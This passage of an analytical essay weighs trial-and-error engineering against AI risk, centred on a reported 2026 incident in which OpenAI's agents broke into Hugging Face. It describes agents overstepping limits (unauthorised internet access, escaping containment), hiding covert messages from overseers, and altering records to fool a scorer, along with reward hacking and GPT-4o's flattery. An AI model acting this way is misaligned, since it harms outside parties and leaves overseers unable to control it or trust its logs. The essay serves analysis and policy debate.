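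OpenAI had also seen warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down the internal service that hosted the board. The security team rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the messages, and let the evaluations resume. Those in charge of the repair did not know why the board mattered, and by 8 July the agents had made another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warnings that the company missed.

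Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether any of its data was affected. Three days later OpenAI found that the intruders were its own agents.

Outsiders had described this kind of danger well before July. In January 2025 METR argued in a post that AI models can be dangerous before their public release. In May 2026 it documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) says that people often dismissed such predictions as hypothetical or alarmist.

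Watt's warning about high-pressure steam did not explain where a boiler would burst, and OpenAI could not have learned from METR's report which of its services would leak. But 44 incidents were a good reason to run the monitors on every evaluation. This case is hard to reconcile with the ordinary-engineering claim. OpenAI's engineers knew about reward hacking and had spent heavily on stopping it, yet they left the monitors off a test in which they gave agents skilled at hacking problems that might have no solution.

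After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the score-based training described above, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

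The problem continued despite these measures. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI said it would pause all other tool use by its most capable models. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A few months without an incident would prove little about safety, for the same statistical reason that a few million miles without a death prove little about the safety of a robotaxi.

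### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release in late September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal.

In this case the developer found a failure mode before customers encountered it, and gave up a product to avoid it. That fits the ordinary-engineering claim, except that the engineers had been prompted. They had spent the summer investigating agents that exceeded their authority, and two senators were asking about those agents. The engineers knew what to test for because of the earlier failure, which is how safety improves according to the trial-and-error claim.

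The decision to cancel the release is a single case, and the public knows about it mainly from the press. Cancelling a release also protects customers better than it protects anyone else, because the model can still do harm if the company keeps running it. OpenAI had never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

### A pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause development if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It removed the promise from its policy in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

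Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described this competitive trap in 2019. Market pressure worked against safety here, and a better understanding of how the systems fail would not have changed the incentive.

Anthropic still looks for failures. Its new policy relies on published reports about the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed the parts of the August 2026 report that deal with misbehaviour in high-stakes settings and with automated research. Anthropic has committed to publishing more hazard analysis but promises less about what it will do with the results. We cannot tell from one company's record over a few months whether this has made an accident more or less likely.

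### What outsiders asked for

Much of the pressure on OpenAI since July has been to find particular failures. In a letter of 9 September, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authority. The office also asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. Sen. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a separate investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*.

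METR wants developers to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder lists questions for such an investigation, including which training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether different agents colluded, and whether the planned remedy addresses the cause. Researchers might also remove part of the training data to see how a model's behaviour changes, which would be the closest equivalent in AI to the water-tank test of the Comet.

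Investigators can do this only if the company gives them access. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood to the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the first signs in May. It did, however, give them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Common Dreams quotes two experts who point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony.

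Some of the other proposals would not require anyone to diagnose the failure. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill called the Kill Switch Act that would allow federal authorities to halt AI models. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. A halt can limit the damage whatever caused it, like the circuit that AECL eventually added to cut off the Therac-25's beam. But someone has to notice the problem first, and OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into another company.

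### What the rules require developers to look for

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without examining how its models might fail, so the audit's value depends on what the procedures cover.

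The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is much more specific about failures. Signing it is voluntary too, but developers can use it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must search systematically for large-scale risks, always including these four: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must usually bring in independent evaluators. After a serious incident, they must report the chain of events and what they know about the root cause. Meta, which signed the White House accord, declined to sign the code in 2025.

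California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must disclose the extent to which they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Six members of the U.S. House have proposed mandatory security audits by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce.

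Neither the European nor the Californian rules would clearly have covered the two failures that OpenAI has described. The EU's duties apply to models that a developer puts on the market, and the main model in the July attack was for internal use. California counts an event as critical if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that tampered with their own logs meet that definition. GPT-4o's ordinary flattery is probably too mild to fall under either set of rules.

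Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that laws should target specific, observable failure modes, so that lawmakers don't have to decide whether superintelligent AI is coming. She also wants a confidential database of near misses, modelled on aviation's. She and a colleague reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy, so lawmakers already have many remedies to consider. A law limited to failures that people have observed would still miss the first failure of a new kind. Kasirzadeh replies that aircraft inspection also began modestly and became strict through decades of learning from failures.

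### What insurers will cover

Many insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

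A few insurers do sell cover, and they examine the system first. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company that began selling policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a model and pays out if the model's performance later drops. For instance, a customer can claim if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95 percent to 85 percent. This kind of policy suits frequent, measurable errors, but it does not help much with an event like the July attack, for which no insurer has a useful record of claims.

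Insurance exclusions for AI apply some pressure, because a business without cover has to pay for its own losses and may choose its AI supplier more carefully. But an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect it the way Hartford inspected the boilers it insured.

### Fifty years of aviation and a few years of AI

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who has worked at OpenAI, sees "some truth" in the idea that AI safety will take care of itself, because people will spend more on making AI safe as they use it for more important work. But he argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that markets and institutions adapt too slowly to rely on. Commercial aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold, whereas Barak expected AI to reach roughly human ability across the board within two to four years.

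A hundredfold fall over 50 years is about 9 percent a year. If AI became safer at that pace, four years would remove less than a third of the danger. He also gives an example from computer security, where a known failure mode went uncorrected for more than twenty years. Researchers knew in 1996 of weaknesses in MD5, a method of checking whether anyone has altered a file. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

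Calendar years may be a misleading measure, however. Airlines often learned from crashes that were years apart, and then had to refit their aircraft one at a time. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o from all users in about a day. Common faults also appear quickly when a model has hundreds of millions of users. Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, which should let engineers carry lessons forward. Downer says aircraft makers do this by changing their designs slowly.

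Even a quick repair can't begin until somebody notices the fault and understands it. This took OpenAI about two days with GPT-4o, because users could see the problem. With the message board, almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the discovery on 20 July. The message board delay is better evidence for Barak's argument, because people outside the company weren't using the model and so couldn't complain about it.

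He also points out that airlines can track one outcome, whether the aircraft landed safely, while a general-purpose system can go wrong in as many ways as people can. For example, a company that counts successful answers will not learn from that count whether its system flatters users.

### Systems that only appear to behave well

Buyers can judge an AI system only by the behaviour they see, so developers have a strong incentive to remove embarrassing failures and a much weaker one to find out whether the system would behave as well when nobody is checking. Some people who work on AI safety fear that the market will therefore fund the wrong research. A developer might train a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, sell it as safe, and never learn whether the training changed its behaviour in general or only in situations that look like tests.

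Regulators, like buyers, can apply pressure. They could refuse to allow a system that merely looks safe, but the experts advising them would need some way to tell it from one that is safe. This pressure therefore still relies on somebody identifying the failure mode.

In the July attack, the agents altered records to get past an automatic scorer. Investigators rely on such records, so the attack makes the worry more concrete. Engineers may find a burst engine disc hard to interpret, but the disc has not been altered to pass inspection. OpenAI was still able to work out what happened, largely because the agents had written out their reasoning. In October METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as they protect their most critical security systems.

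*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, by the cryptographer Wei Dai, distinguishes legible problems, which company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, from those that are obscure or hard to grasp. Dai argues that these leaders are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but may release one with an illegible problem because they don't notice it. If he is right, pressure helps only with legible problems.

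Wei Dai argues that solving a visible problem leaves everybody less time to deal with the problems that leaders cannot see, because it removes a reason for delay and the company releases the next system sooner. He thinks that explaining a hidden problem to decision-makers is almost as good as solving it. He also mentions the objection that researchers may have to solve the visible problems first to learn how to tackle the hidden ones.

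He may also be too optimistic about visible problems. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though its staff had discussed the model's flattery and testers had reported their unease. The message board supports him better, because a problem can evidently be visible to one part of a company and hidden from another. One team saw the board in May, but the people who decided to resume the evaluations in July never learned its significance.

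### Resilience and patching

In a 2026 essay on AI misuse for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against what they call extraordinary government intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harms that have not happened yet, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think stopping dangerous abilities from spreading would require all three, because models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. Governments would have to license models, restrict what researchers publish, and tighten the rules each time the technology improved.

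Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to attacks from any source. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and releasing fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers in response. For years, everyone has had free access to tools that search software for weaknesses far faster than any person can, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, which often lack the staff to defend themselves. They also want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

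They do not claim that pressure alone will produce any of this. They say resilience requires investment and planning, and that the American government has so far done badly at both. Much of the work also consists of finding failure modes, as when a company pays outsiders to report flaws before they cause accidents.

Hugging Face's part in the July events supports Narayanan and Kapoor. It detected and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and it could then close the gaps they had used. Still, Hugging Face was harmed by a failure in OpenAI's test, which is an externality, and improving defences at every possible victim is an expensive substitute for turning on the monitors at OpenAI. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard, rules for such tests would be fairly ordinary, since they would respond to harm that has happened and restrict the company that caused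 it.

Nicholas Decker, who writes about economics, makes a broader case by comparing AI with aviation in his post *AI Alignment is the Default*. He writes that nobody has a grand theory of why aircraft crash. Engineers find that an engine failed from metal fatigue, require inspections, and move on to the next problem. They also test in advance, build in backup parts, and watch for anything unusual, so that they can find problems before a crash. But they don't work on keeping flying saucers in the air, because nobody has built one. He thinks that people who worried about AI in the 2000s correctly described the basic problem, machines doing things their makers didn't want, but imagined the wrong kind of machine.

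This is the trial-and-error claim with a good deal of hazard analysis added. The GPT-4o episode fits it well, as does the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, where OpenAI tested for a kind of failure it had recently encountered. Even the July attack gives Decker some support, since ordinary controls of the sort he recommends could apparently have made it far less likely.

His further claim, that an aligned AI "is simply a capable one", is harder to defend. OpenAI found that reward hacks became more complex as its models became more capable, and the agents in July needed considerable skill to do what nobody wanted. A commenter on the post also objected that *AI 2040*, the plan Decker was criticising, would slow development only after capable systems exist, so researchers would have real systems to study.

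Decker's method also needs early failures to be survivable, the limit Wildavsky set on trial and error. The failures at OpenAI were survivable. In July, some of the agents declined to take part in the attack, and the rest spent days trying to fool a scorer that was not checking their method. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.
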